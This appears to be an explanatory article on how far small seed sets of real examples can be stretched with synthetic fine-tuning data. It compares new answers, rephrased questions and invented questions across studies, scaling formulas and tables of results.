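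Rephrased questions lasted longer on GSM8K, where they levelled off at around 41%, but on Spider they had nothing more to give after 5,000 examples. New questions kept helping on all three tasks up to the largest volume, which was 1,000 examples per seed. On GSM8K, the last doubling still added five points. (Self-Instruct, which also generated new tasks, saw its human ratings flatten at around 90 instructions per seed, but GPT-3 was a much weaker generator.)

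The generation method therefore mattered more than the amount of data. On Spider, a developer with 100 seed examples would have done better with 2,500 new questions than with any number of new answers.

### How more data can make a student worse

Chan and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on other data. This is plausible because the questions were repeated so often. With 100 seeds and 100,000 new answers, each question appears 1,000 times in the training set. The students were trained on the full set three times, so they processed each question 3,000 times.

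Fine-tuning trains a student model to predict the right answer to a given question. If there are only 100 questions, the student can memorise their answers without getting better at answering questions in general. Memorising is harder when each question has many different solutions, but a teacher's thousand attempts at the same easy problem will mostly be alike. Results on Spider may have suffered most because a simple database question often has one natural query.

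An experiment with a single seed shows the effect at its most extreme. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) had seven commercial models solve one maths problem 100 times each. They kept 600 correct solutions and fine-tuned four student models on them, and all four got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six maths benchmarks, for example, fell from 27.3% to 22.9%.

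The researchers then used the same problem differently. Ten open models produced 100 attempts at it, some right and some wrong, and the commercial models critiqued them. The students trained on 600 critiques, with the problem and one attempt as the input and the critique as the output. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 42.2%. Other researchers have measured the untrained model at 32.2% rather than 27.3%, which would shrink the gain but not remove it. Training the same model on solutions to about 40,900 different problems left it below 29%.

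So one seed supported 600 useful examples of one kind and none of another. In the critique data, the input changed with each attempt, and the student had to look for errors instead of repeating a known solution. The model had also seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and the critiques probably helped it use what it already knew. A problem from an unfamiliar field might support far fewer useful examples.

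Repetition is not always harmful, however. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over a small dataset of long reasoning chains with fewer passes over a large one, keeping the number of training updates fixed. Training on the small dataset gave better results on every model and benchmark tested. The researchers say they do not know why. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) similarly describes a 7-billion-parameter student model that kept improving until the fifth or sixth pass over its data.

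The number of questions probably explains the difference. AceReason's final dataset drew on about 383,000, so even after six passes its student model had trained on each question far fewer times than Chan and colleagues' students had trained on theirs. Long chains of reasoning may also contain more to learn than short solutions to school problems. Making several passes over varied data is normal practice, but generating hundreds of answers to the same few questions is risky.

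### Larger seed sets

In the BARE experiment, 100 seeds were enough for 1,000 maths problems, but would 100 also be enough for 50,000? Chan and colleagues' results for new questions on GSM8K suggest that they would not:

| Generated examples | 100 seeds | 1,000 seeds | 7,500 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 27.8% |
| 5,000 | 37.8% | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 48.9% | 53.1% |
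| 50,000 | 48.3% | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.2% |

With 1,000 generated examples, 7,500 seeds did no better than 100, which agrees with BARE. With 50,000 generated examples, the larger seed set was ahead by 18 points. The number of real seeds matters more as the generated dataset grows, because a small dataset cannot contain all the variety in a large seed set.

Seed count mattered less on Spider. With 50,000 new questions, the student scored 69.7% from 100 seeds, 70.2% from 1,000 and 72.4% from 7,000. For this task, 100 seeds were nearly enough at any volume of synthetic data, possibly because the students were already close to the teacher's 77.3% and better coverage of the task could not help much more. ARC-Challenge fell in between, at 70.2%, 75.6% and 75.9%.

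The choice of method also matters less when seeds are plentiful. This table gives the lead of new questions over new answers at 100,000 examples, in percentage points:

| Task | 100 seeds | 1,000 seeds | Full seed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.4 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Spider | 30.5 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

With the full seed sets, the differences are too small to rule out chance. New answers also kept helping for longer. On GSM8K, they raised the student's accuracy from 60.5% at 50,000 examples to 65.8% at 100,000. Even 100,000 examples is only about 13 answers per question, a ratio the 100-seed experiment passed before it reached 2,500 examples.

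Generating new questions can work about as well as generating new answers with far fewer seeds. On GSM8K, 100 seeds expanded into 100,000 new questions gave 53.5%, about the same as 1,000 seeds expanded into 50,000 new answers (53.7%). On ARC-Challenge, new questions also needed only about a tenth as many seeds. On Spider, new questions from 100 seeds scored 71.2%, compared with 72.3% for new answers from all 7,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer who cannot get more real examples can therefore recover some of the lost performance by having the generator write questions, at least on tasks the generator knows well.

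### A formula for the limit

Chan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results. They adapted it from research on pretraining, where it describes how text loses value as a model reads it again:

Acc = E − A/S^α − B/(S + S·R*·(1 − e^(−(Q/S)/R*)))^β

Acc is the student's accuracy as a fraction, S is the number of seeds, and Q is the number of answers the teacher generates, which equals the number of training examples. The other six letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each task and method.

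E is the highest accuracy possible with unlimited seeds and unlimited generation. The next term, A/S^α, is the accuracy lost because there are too few seeds. It contains no Q, so generating more data cannot reduce it.

The last term is the accuracy lost from having too little training data. Its denominator, before the exponent β, is a kind of effective number of examples, in which each repeated use of a seed counts for less than the one before. The nth answer to a seed adds about e^(−n/R*) of an example. For new answers on GSM8K, R* is 27, so the 27th answer to a question counts as 0.37 of an example and the 100th as only 0.025. The teacher's answers can add at most 27 effective examples per seed, however many it writes.

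The limit for 100 seeds follows from this. The constants for new answers on GSM8K are E = 1, A = 0.401, α = 0.144, B = 1.856, β = 0.176 and R* = 27.012.

- The loss from having few seeds is 0.401/100^0.144 = 0.401/1.94 = 0.207.
- With unlimited answers, the effective number of examples is 100 × (1 + 27.012) = 2,801, and the remaining loss is 1.856/2,801^0.176 = 1.856/4.04 = 0.459.
- The accuracy is 1 − 0.207 − 0.459 = 0.334.

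100 seeds lead to about 33%, close to the student's best result of 34.2%. The formula gives 33.2% at 10,000 answers and almost no further gain from the next 90,000.

With 1,000 seeds and 100,000 answers, the first loss falls to 0.148, the effective number of examples is 27,346, and the second loss is 0.307. The predicted accuracy is 54.4%. The measured accuracy was 52.7%, compared with 53.7% for half as many answers. Unlimited answers would raise the predicted accuracy only to 54.6%.

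The formula also estimates that the limit for new answers would rise from 33% with 100 seeds to about 41% with 200 and about 49% with 500. These figures are interpolations, because Chan and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 1,000 seeds, but they suggest that collecting another 100 real questions would have helped far more than generating another 90,000 answers.

R* roughly measures how much useful data each method can generate from a seed. On GSM8K, R* is 27 for new answers, 79 for rephrased questions and 386 for new questions, so 100 seeds can provide at most about 2,800, 8,000 and 38,700 effective examples, respectively. In the formula, these limits are proportional to the number of seeds, so raising a method's limit tenfold requires ten times as many seeds.

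### Problems with the published constants

Some of the formula's constants appear to be misprinted in the paper, so they are worth checking against the measured scores before use. For new questions on GSM8K, the paper gives β as 1.699. With that value, the formula predicts 85% accuracy for 100 seeds and 100,000 examples, but the student scored 53.5%. The decimal point has probably slipped one place, since the other two methods have β values of 0.176 and 0.170 on this task. A β of 0.17 gives 51.7% for 100 seeds, 63.3% for 1,000 (measured 64.1%) and 67.4% for 7,500 (measured 68.2%).

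Two more sets of constants fail the same check. The set for new questions on ARC-Challenge predicts 99.6% where the student scored 73.1%, and moving the decimal point does not correct it. The set for rephrased questions on Spider predicts a limit of 47% with 100 seeds, but the student reached 55%. Its values for E and A are both 0.771, which looks like a copying error. The other six sets give predictions close to the measured scores.

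The equation in the paper is missing a bracket, so it is unclear what β applies to. β must apply to the whole denominator. If it applied only to the part with the exponential, the limit for new answers from 100 GSM8K seeds would be 79% instead of 33%.

A correct version of the formula would also be of limited use to a developer. Before fitting, Chan and colleagues replaced each score with the highest one reached with the same or smaller numbers of seeds and examples. The formula can therefore level off but never fall, which hides the losses on Spider. They report an R² above 0.98 for every task and method, but each fit uses six constants for 21 scores, at only three seed sizes. The value of 1 for E on GSM8K is the maximum the researchers allowed, so it doesn't mean that a 7-billion-parameter student would ever solve every problem.

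### When to switch from new answers to new questions

Comparing methods by the number of examples flatters new questions, which take twice as many queries as new answers. Here are the measured GSM8K scores for equal numbers of queries:

| Seeds | Queries | Budget ratio | All spent on new answers | All spent on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 10,000 | 1.3 | 52.8% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
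| 7,500 | 100,000 | 13 | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 32.8% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 32.1% | 48.3% |

Generating new answers works better than generating new questions until the number of queries per seed becomes large. Chan and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that, with 100 seeds, the switch comes at a budget ratio of 27 to 51 queries per seed, depending on the task, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000 queries in total. The average ratio was 17.6 for 1,000 seeds and 16.4 for the full seed sets. With Mistral 7B as the student and 1,000 GSM8K seeds, the ratio was 12.

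Individual tasks varied a good deal around the averages, ranging from 8 to 26 for 1,000 seeds. A developer can safely use new answers below about 10 queries per seed and new questions above about 50. Between those values, the difference is usually small.

The ratio at which to switch to new questions also depends on costs. Chan and colleagues counted every query equally, but their prompt for a new question asks the generator to write a question, solve it as a check and then write the final version. That is probably more text than a single answer, so a developer who pays by the word should switch somewhat later. If people review every example, the cost per example matters more than the cost per query, and the switch should come earlier. With 100 seeds and equal numbers of examples, new questions were clearly ahead on all three tasks by 2,500 examples.

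New answers to the same question help only if the answers can vary, as solutions to maths problems do. If the task is to sort support emails into 12 types, a second answer to the same email just repeats the label, unless the student model also learns to explain its choice. A developer training on labels alone therefore needs rephrased or new emails.

*When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did not find the switch. It started from about 2,000 questions each in mathematics and physics. For the same number of training examples, training on more answers to the original questions worked better than training on synthesised questions.

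### Cheap question writers and unchecked answers

In the main experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote both the questions and the answers. Chan and colleagues also tested whether a cheaper model could write the questions, trying three smaller ones with 1,000 GSM8K seeds and up to 10,000 examples. The large model still wrote all the answers.

For rephrasing, even the weakest model, Llama 2 7B, did about as well as the others. When it wrote new questions, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 15% at 10,000 examples. The two newer models with 8 billion parameters caused no such drop. Rewording a problem is much easier than inventing one that makes sense and has a single answer, and Llama 2 7B could solve only 15% of GSM8K problems itself. A developer can use a small model for rephrasing, but the model needs to be reasonably good at the task to invent questions.

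The researchers also tested whether checking the answers helps. They used Spider's real answers to remove wrong ones from the data made with new answers and rephrased questions. In one test, they compared checked and unchecked training sets of equal size. In another, they generated up to 100,000 examples and let the checked set become smaller. Checking did not significantly improve results in either test.

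Chan and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. First, a wrong answer from a much stronger model may still contain mostly sound reasoning. Second, checking removes about 10% of the questions entirely, because the teacher never answered them correctly. These are presumably the hard ones, so the student gets no training on the questions where it would help most.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found much the same with newer models. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write 63,200 answers to maths questions, used each of several filters to choose 31,600 of them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each selection.

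| Training data | Average on maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 answers | 65.6% |
| 31,600 chosen at random | 64.8% |
| 31,600 that GPT had judged correct | 61.4% |

Filtering data by checking it with GPT worked slightly worse than picking data at random. None of the study's filters helped enough in maths, code or science to justify throwing data away.

These results apply to teachers that are usually right. The Spider results don't show that errors are harmless when the generator is wrong in four cases out of ten, as GPT-3 was in Self-Instruct. Grading 50 or 100 generated answers by hand is a quick way to test a generator before deciding whether to build a checker.

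### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The newer studies each cover only part of Chan and colleagues' grid, but they broadly agree with it.

Several studies looked at low budget ratios, where generating new answers to existing questions should do well. Guha and colleagues kept the training set at 31,600 examples and varied the number of answers per question. After exact duplicates were removed, the student trained on science questions averaged 35.0% across all benchmarks with one answer per question, 35.8% with four and 36.2% with 16. The dataset with 16 answers per question contained about 2,000 different questions, and it was at least as good as the one with 31,600. Chan and colleagues would expect new answers to lose their advantage at a ratio close to 16.

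*Klear-AgentForge* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that fix software. Adding new tasks and adding more recorded attempts at the same tasks gave similar gains. In AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, nearly doubling the number of answers per question also improved the student, though a regression on its seven datasets gave more weight to new questions. Both studies started with large collections of tasks, so their results don't show how much synthetic data 100 seeds could support.

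Other studies increased the amount of synthetic data until the gains levelled off. *CASTLE* (2026) trained a model to rank search results entirely on synthetic data, for a search service that had no user data yet. Accuracy rose from 0.755 with 1,000 examples to 0.869 with 5,000, stayed there up to 20,000, and reached 0.884 with 50,000. The researchers think accuracy plateaued because the synthetic data lacked variety, so improving how it was generated would help more than adding more of it. That is plausible, but they varied only the amount of data, and the rise at 50,000 suggests that the plateau was not a firm limit.

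The size of the student model can also limit how much synthetic data is useful. In *Optimsyn* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student improved on most benchmarks up to 25,000 or 30,000 synthetic examples, but its scores were flat or slightly lower at 40,000. A 14-billion-parameter student did best overall at 40,000. Chan and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter students, so some of their plateaus might have come later with a larger one.

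A small seed set can still limit synthetic data when the generator writes new questions. In the GSM8K experiment of *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, GPT-4.1 had to write roughly a thousand variants of each problem in the smallest seed set. Although GPT-4.1 is a strong generator, it could not make up for the missing seeds because the prompt allowed only close variants.

The largest recent test of a fixed set of source texts comes from continued pretraining, where the aim is to teach a model facts from documents rather than to train it on a task. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated up to 700 million tokens (word pieces) from 265 stories, about 400 times the length of the originals. They used one method to write questions and answers about the stories and three others to rewrite the stories in different ways. They then tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama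 model on reading-comprehension questions.

When Han and colleagues used each method alone, scores levelled off below those of an untrained model that could look up passages from the stories while answering. A larger generator made the rewritten documents more useful but barely improved the questions and answers. Combining the three kinds of rewritten document didn't help much because the student learned similar things from each.

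A mixture of half questions and answers and half rewritten documents did help. Accuracy rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the data, up to 700 million tokens, where it reached 67.0%, slightly above the model that could look things up. Telling the generator to focus each rewritten document on a particular question improved the results further. The stories were the same throughout, so the early plateaus came from the methods, not from exhausting the source. A developer whose scores have stopped rising could try a second kind of generated data before concluding that the seeds are used up.

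## Is effort better spent on new real examples or on more generation?

Suppose a developer has a few hundred real examples and a working generator. They could spend the next week collecting more real examples or generating more data from the existing ones. Guo and colleagues call the first option source expansion and the second fixed-source synthesis. Their definition of "source" includes both the seed questions and the generator, so switching to a stronger generator also counts as source expansion.

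Earlier studies usually enlarged the seed set as the dataset grew, which mixes the effects of the two. Guo and colleagues changed one thing at a time and found that once the training set was large, new real questions helped more than new answers to old questions. Other researchers have found data for which this isn't true, and the results on invented questions contradict those of Chan and colleagues.

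### What a fixed source can teach

Guo and colleagues start from a simple model in which everything a student can learn from the data consists of many small features, such as a skill, a pattern of reasoning or a type of answer. A draw is one new answer to every seed question, and q is the chance that one draw exposes a given feature. The chance of missing the feature is 1 − q in one draw and (1 − q)^r in r independent draws.

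If the student benefits from a feature as soon as it has appeared once, and feature f adds a_f points to the test score, then accuracy after r draws is

P(r) = P∞ − Σ a_f (1 − q_f)^r.

P∞ is the accuracy once every feature that the source can expose has appeared.

Take three features worth 10 points each. A single draw exposes the first with a chance of 50%, the second with 10% and the third with 1%. This is the chance that each has appeared at least once, with the expected gain:

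| Answers per question | Common (50%) | Less common (10%) | Rare (1%) | Points gained, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 6.1 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 57% | 8% | 16.4 |
| 32 | 100% | 97% | 28% | 22.4 |
| 128 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 27.2 |

The first 8 answers add 16.4 points, the next 24 add 6.0, and the next 96 add only 4.8. A fourth feature with q = 0, such as a topic that no seed question covers, would add nothing in any row. One new seed on that topic could raise its q above zero, and so could a stronger teacher that can apply a technique the old one never used. In this model, only source expansion can raise P∞.

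A real task has a great many features, and the rare ones determine how the curve ends. After r draws, the features still missing are mostly those with a q below about 1/r. Guo and colleagues assume that rare features follow a power law, so that near q = 0 the points available from features with exposure probability q have density c·q^(α−1). For large r, (1 − q)^r is close to e^(−rq), and the missing points add up to

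∫ c·q^(α−1)·e^(−rq) dq = c·Γ(α)·r^(−α),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Γ(α) is the gamma function, which is just a number once α is fixed. Writing A for c·Γ(α) gives the formula they fit to their data:

P(r) ≈ P∞ − A·r^(−α).

With invented constants of P∞ = 45%, A = 15 points and α = 0.5, accuracy would be 30% with one answer per question, 37.5% with 4, 41.3% with 16 and 43.1% with 64. Each fourfold increase in answers per question halves the gap between accuracy and its 45% limit.

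### If rare features are scarce

The idea behind this derivation predates synthetic data. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) describes a toy learner that stores every feature it has seen and guesses on new ones. It makes an error on a feature of frequency θ when the feature is absent from the first n examples and appears in the next, which has probability θ(1 − θ)^n.

The shape of the learning curve depends on how often each situation occurs. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), if K situations are equally common, the share not yet mastered after D trials is e^(−D/K), so the curve is exponential. If a few situations are very common and many are rare, the curve is a power law.

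This affects when to stop generating. If every feature had a q of 10%, the student would miss 43% of the available points after 8 answers per question, 3% after 32 and practically none after 128, so there would be a clear stopping point. With a heavy tail, the gains shrink but continue. In the formula Chan and colleagues fitted, the value of repeated answers fades exponentially, so it predicts an earlier and firmer plateau.

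*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that with a finite number of features, the unseen part eventually shrinks exponentially, so even with a heavy tail, the power law can describe only the earlier decline.

Besides the heavy tail, the derivation assumes that one exposure is enough to learn a feature, that the features' contributions add up, and that draws are independent. None of these assumptions is quite true. Student models often need several examples of the same thing, and instruction-tuned generators produce repetitive output. The derivation also implies that accuracy never falls, but Chan and colleagues saw it fall on Spider. Coverage produces a curve that rises and flattens whatever the distribution of q, so diminishing returns alone are not evidence for the power law.

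### Up to 32 correct answers per question

For their main experiments, Guo and colleagues took 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics questions from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. A teacher model answered each question at a high temperature (1.2) until it had 32 correct answers. Another model checked its answers against the official one. Guo and colleagues excluded questions without enough correct answers, so the hardest questions are probably under-represented.

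There were two teachers, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the weaker Qwen2.5-72B, and two students, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained every teacher-student pair on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers per question, three times each, and scored the students on separate questions from the same collection. Here are the results for Llama with DeepSeek as its teacher:

| Answers per question | Mathematics | Physics |
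|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 32.4% | 26.5% |
| 8 | 34.7% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 31.1% |
| 32 | 38.6% | 32.7% |

Returns diminished only mildly. In mathematics, the second answer to each question added 2.5 points, and the last 16 answers together added 1.9. Each of the last three doublings in the number of answers added roughly two points in both subjects, and scores showed no sign of levelling off.

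With Qwen as the teacher, Llama's scores stopped improving between 16 and 32 answers, at about 34% in mathematics and 27% in physics, well below Qwen's own 46.6% and 36.5%. Replacing Qwen's 32 answers with DeepSeek's raised Llama's scores by 4.6 points in mathematics and 6.0 in physics. Developers who can't get more real examples can instead expand the source by using a better generator, which is often easier to obtain.

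Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to the results for up to 16 answers and used it to predict the score at 32, for all four pairs in both subjects. The average error was 0.45 points. A straight line through the scores, plotted against the logarithm of r, missed by 0.54 points, and reusing the score at 16 as the prediction missed by 0.85. Repeated training runs at 32 answers had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.9 points, so the formula's advantage over the straight line means little.

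The forecasts reach only one doubling ahead and give almost no information about where P∞ lies. They do support training on 4, 8 and 16 answers per question, plotting the scores and extending the line to predict the score at 32 before generating that many.

### A new question or another answer?

To compare the two options, Guo and colleagues drew random subsets with a quarter and half of the seed questions, then matched the number of training examples by using more answers per question in the smaller subsets. The largest mathematics set, for example, had about 14,700 examples, with 8 answers per question for all 1,833 questions, 16 for half of them or 32 for a quarter.

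In physics, the full set of questions was best at every training-set size. In mathematics, a quarter of the questions did as well as the full set with small training sets but worse with large ones. The coverage model predicts this, since the common features of a small question set appear early and later answers mostly repeat them.

A larger check used mixed science and engineering questions from an NVIDIA post-training dataset, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. Accuracy barely rose when the researchers added answers to a fixed pool of 80,000 or 160,000 questions, but it rose steeply when they added new questions with one answer each. At 320,000 examples, the set with one answer per question gave higher accuracy than either fixed pool. So even a developer with 80,000 questions can gain more from new questions than from more answers. However, the fixed pools had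 at most four answers per question, too few to show the effect of heavy resampling.

These comparisons use equal numbers of examples, but a real question usually costs far more than a generated answer, so the result could be different at equal spending.

There is also strong evidence against a general rule. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same test on competition mathematics. They kept the total number of attempts at 64,000 and varied the number of problems from 500 (128 attempts each) to 16,000 (4 each). They then discarded wrong answers and trained four base models on the rest. Average scores on five benchmarks were virtually identical whether the data came from 500 problems or 16,000.

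The number of questions doesn't explain the disagreement, because the quarter set in mathematics had about 460, close to the 500 problems Yu and colleagues used. The amount of repetition doesn't explain it either. Roughly half of the attempts in a related experiment by Yu and colleagues were correct, so their 500 problems probably had around 60 answers each, more than Guo and colleagues ever used.

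Yu and colleagues suggest that long worked solutions mainly teach a student model to organise knowledge it already has, by breaking a problem into parts, linking the steps and keeping a derivation going. Two of their experiments support this. Models improved even when trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. Models trained only on solutions with wrong final answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones. If so, training on 500 problems may teach this skill as well as training on 16,000.

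Graduate physics questions also test knowledge, and a student can't learn an unfamiliar law from fifty solutions to an unrelated problem. This would explain why new questions helped in one study and not in the other, but nobody has tested it by running both kinds of task with the same models. The benchmarks also differ, since Guo and colleagues tested on questions from the same collection as the seeds, and covering more of that collection's topics should help most on such a test.

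Guha and colleagues found that fewer questions with more answers each worked about as well as more questions with fewer answers. The regression in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* gave more weight to new questions (4.8) than to answers per question (2.6) on a common scale. But it can't separate the two effects cleanly, because the first four datasets had one answer per question and some of the later steps raised both numbers at once. Nearly doubling the number of answers to about the same questions still raised the score on the AIME 2025 competition from 41.3% to 49.3%.

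When the task uses a company's own complaint categories or coding scheme, the model usually lacks information about the cases, which favours collecting more real examples. If the model gets the facts right but makes reasoning errors, generating more worked answers to the existing questions is a reasonable first step.

### Scaling by adding documents

The best-known scaling formula for synthetic fine-tuning data comes from *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which used a large set of web pages as its source instead of a small set of finished questions. Classifiers picked about 520,000 mathematical documents from a large web collection, and a language model turned these into questions in three ways.

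The simplest method extracted any questions the document already contained and wrote a few more like them, but many of the results were duplicates. In the second method, the model listed the document's topics and key concepts, then wrote questions that combined two or three of them. The third method worked across documents. It built a graph linking concepts that occur in the same document, walked along it at random to collect related concepts, and retrieved the two documents that matched best. The model then wrote questions from these concepts and documents. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, wrote the answers, and nobody checked them.

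The three methods gave 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues trained Llama base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on growing subsets and measured the error rate on MATH. The results followed what is known as the rectified scaling law:

L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E.

L is the error rate after training on D tokens, and E is the error that remains with unlimited data. B and β set the size of the removable error and how fast it shrinks. D_l represents what the model had already learned in pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, D is zero and the error is B/D_l + E, so a model that starts out better has a smaller B/D_l. The formula without D_l would give an infinite error at that point, and it fitted the 3-billion-parameter model badly. Guo and colleagues' formula has the same shape with D_l set to zero and the number of answers in place of D, but its ceiling is specific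 to a particular set of seeds and teacher.

Curves fitted to the smaller subsets correctly predicted the scores for the full dataset, which were 60.0% for the 3-billion model and 71.3% for the 8-billion one. Qin and colleagues then extended the curves much further:

| Tokens of synthetic data | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 10 billion | 64.6% | 73.2% |
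| 50 billion | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion | 84.4% | 83.2% |

The claim that synthetic data stops yielding worthwhile gains at around 300 billion tokens comes from extrapolating these curves to 67 times the size of the largest dataset in the study. The same curves predict that the smaller model will overtake the larger one before a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe of two models trained on the same data. Small errors in the constants evidently have a large effect this far beyond the measured range.

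The projection also assumes that later data would be as fresh as the first 4.5 billion tokens. At the same average length, 300 billion tokens would be about 490 million examples, so the existing documents would have to yield over 900 questions each, compared with about 14 in the actual dataset. Past some point the researchers would need new documents, or gains would level off earlier than the formula predicts. The 300-billion figure is of no practical use to a developer with a hundred seeds.

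### Other ways to use the same seeds

If new real examples are out of reach, can a cleverer method get more out of the old ones? Guo and colleagues tried eight variations on plain resampling while keeping the seeds and the teacher the same. These are the best scores of the Llama student with DeepSeek as the teacher, for the variations they tested on this pair:

| Change to the pipeline | Mathematics | Physics |
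|---|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 38.6% | 32.7% |
| Lower temperature (0.6) | 39.5% | 32.7% |
| Almost no randomness (0.001) | 36.3% | 31.7% |
| Choosing the most varied answers | 39.2% | 32.8% |
| Answering as different personas | 36.7% | 31.5% |
| No check for correctness | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Rewriting wrong answers as corrected ones | 38.8% | 32.4% |

None of the variations gave a steady gain. The two largest drops in mathematics came from using personas and from removing almost all randomness, which makes a teacher's answers nearly identical. In the main mathematics experiment with Qwen2-7B, the average effect of the eight variations ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.35.

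The variations changed the data as intended. In physics, personas made the answers to each question differ more in wording (the average distance rose from 0.48 to 0.55), but the student model still lost 0.8 points. Variety in wording is easy to produce and measure, but it did not help the student here.

Dropping the correctness check raised the share of wrong answers in physics from 3% to 43% but hardly affected the student model. Part of that increase came from hard questions that the check had excluded. When the researchers kept the questions the same, 15% of the answers were wrong and the student model's score fell by half a point.

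Wrong answers can be worth adding when data is very scarce. Yu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 correct solutions and then on the same 512 plus five times as many wrong ones. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 26.4%. The second dataset was six times as large, so this shows only that adding wrong solutions was better than adding nothing, not that they were better than correct ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. The wrong solutions were also long and most of their steps were sound, so the result may not apply to tasks like labeling support emails, where a wrong label includes no sound steps.

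The remaining option was to have DeepSeek write new multiple-choice questions from the seeds, which left about four for each original after filtering. With the same number of answers per question, student models trained on the new questions did better than those trained on the originals, but they also had about four times as many examples. Adding answers to the original questions until the totals were equal reversed the result. Guo and colleagues conclude that the apparent benefit of inventing questions came from the larger dataset.

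### Why do two careful studies disagree about invented questions?

Chan and colleagues found the opposite within the range Guo and colleagues tested, 4 to 32 examples per seed. With 1,000 seeds and 25 examples per seed, student models trained on invented questions outscored those trained on new answers by 5.4 points on GSM8K, 6.3 on Spider and 1.6 on ARC-Challenge. No experiment has reconciled the two studies, so the explanations below are hypotheses, some of which fit the evidence better than others.

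The easiest explanation to rule out is that the two studies conflict because they measure budgets differently. Chan and colleagues usually compare methods by number of queries, while Guo and colleagues compare them by number of training examples. Counting training examples is more favorable to invented questions, so putting both studies on the same basis makes the conflict larger.

Unchecked answers are a more plausible explanation. SuperGPQA's seed questions come with official answers, but an invented question has only the answer its generator wrote, which may often be wrong on graduate-level material. Checking solutions against a wrong answer would discard correct ones and keep mistaken ones that match it. The teacher model used by Chan and colleagues solved 95% of GSM8K problems, so it had far fewer chances to make such errors.

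Wrong answers did little harm in other experiments, which counts against this explanation. Guo and colleagues saw almost no loss when they removed the check, and the models that Yu and colleagues trained only on wrong solutions were nearly as good as the others. Neither experiment covers defective questions, with two right options or none. Such questions could do more harm than wrong answers to good questions, and they are probably more common in graduate physics than in school arithmetic.

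The invented questions may also have been too easy. In their printed prompt, Guo and colleagues ask for questions of similar difficulty, but they tell the generator to write a simpler one if it isn't confident that there is a single correct answer. A generator that followed this instruction carefully would write simpler questions most often on the hard topics. Difficulty seems to matter for this kind of training. When Guha and colleagues chose questions that a model had rated as hard, or that drew the longest answers, scores in code and mathematics were about four to six points higher than with randomly chosen questions.

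The studies also differ in the number of distinct questions. Guo and colleagues had about four invented questions per seed and answered each up to eight times. With 25 examples per seed, Chan and colleagues had up to 25 different questions for each seed. At five examples per seed, where the two designs are most alike, Chan and colleagues' invented questions led by only 2.0 points on GSM8K and not at all on ARC-Challenge, though they already led by 4.2 on Spider. Much of the disagreement therefore arises where one study was adding questions and the other was adding answers to the same few. Inventing 32 questions per seed and answering each once would be a simple test of whether the number of distinct questions explains it.

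The student models also differed. Llama 2 7B started out so weak that almost any new problem might have taught it something. But its weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held for Mistral 7B, and the student models in Guo and colleagues' study clearly benefited from more questions when the questions were real.

A third result, from Qin and colleagues, suggests that the richness of the seed matters. They generated up to 150 questions from each of 2,000 documents. Questions built from recombined concepts kept improving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to 300,000 examples. Rephrasing about 6,500 questions extracted from the same documents, or rewriting them with personas, stopped helping earlier. A web page on probability contains definitions, worked cases and asides that one question leaves unused, while a multiple-choice question has much less to recombine.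 The study didn't include plain resampling of answers, so it doesn't show which method works best, but it does show that invented questions can keep helping when the source is fixed.

Difficulty and the small number of distinct questions seem to me the likeliest causes, and both could be at work.

A developer can choose by checking how well the generator solves the real seeds. If it solves them reliably, invented questions are probably a good choice beyond ten or so examples per seed. If it often fails on them, extra answers to the real questions are safer, and spending a few hours finding another fifty real cases will probably help more than either kind of generation.

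## Does it matter which real examples serve as seeds?

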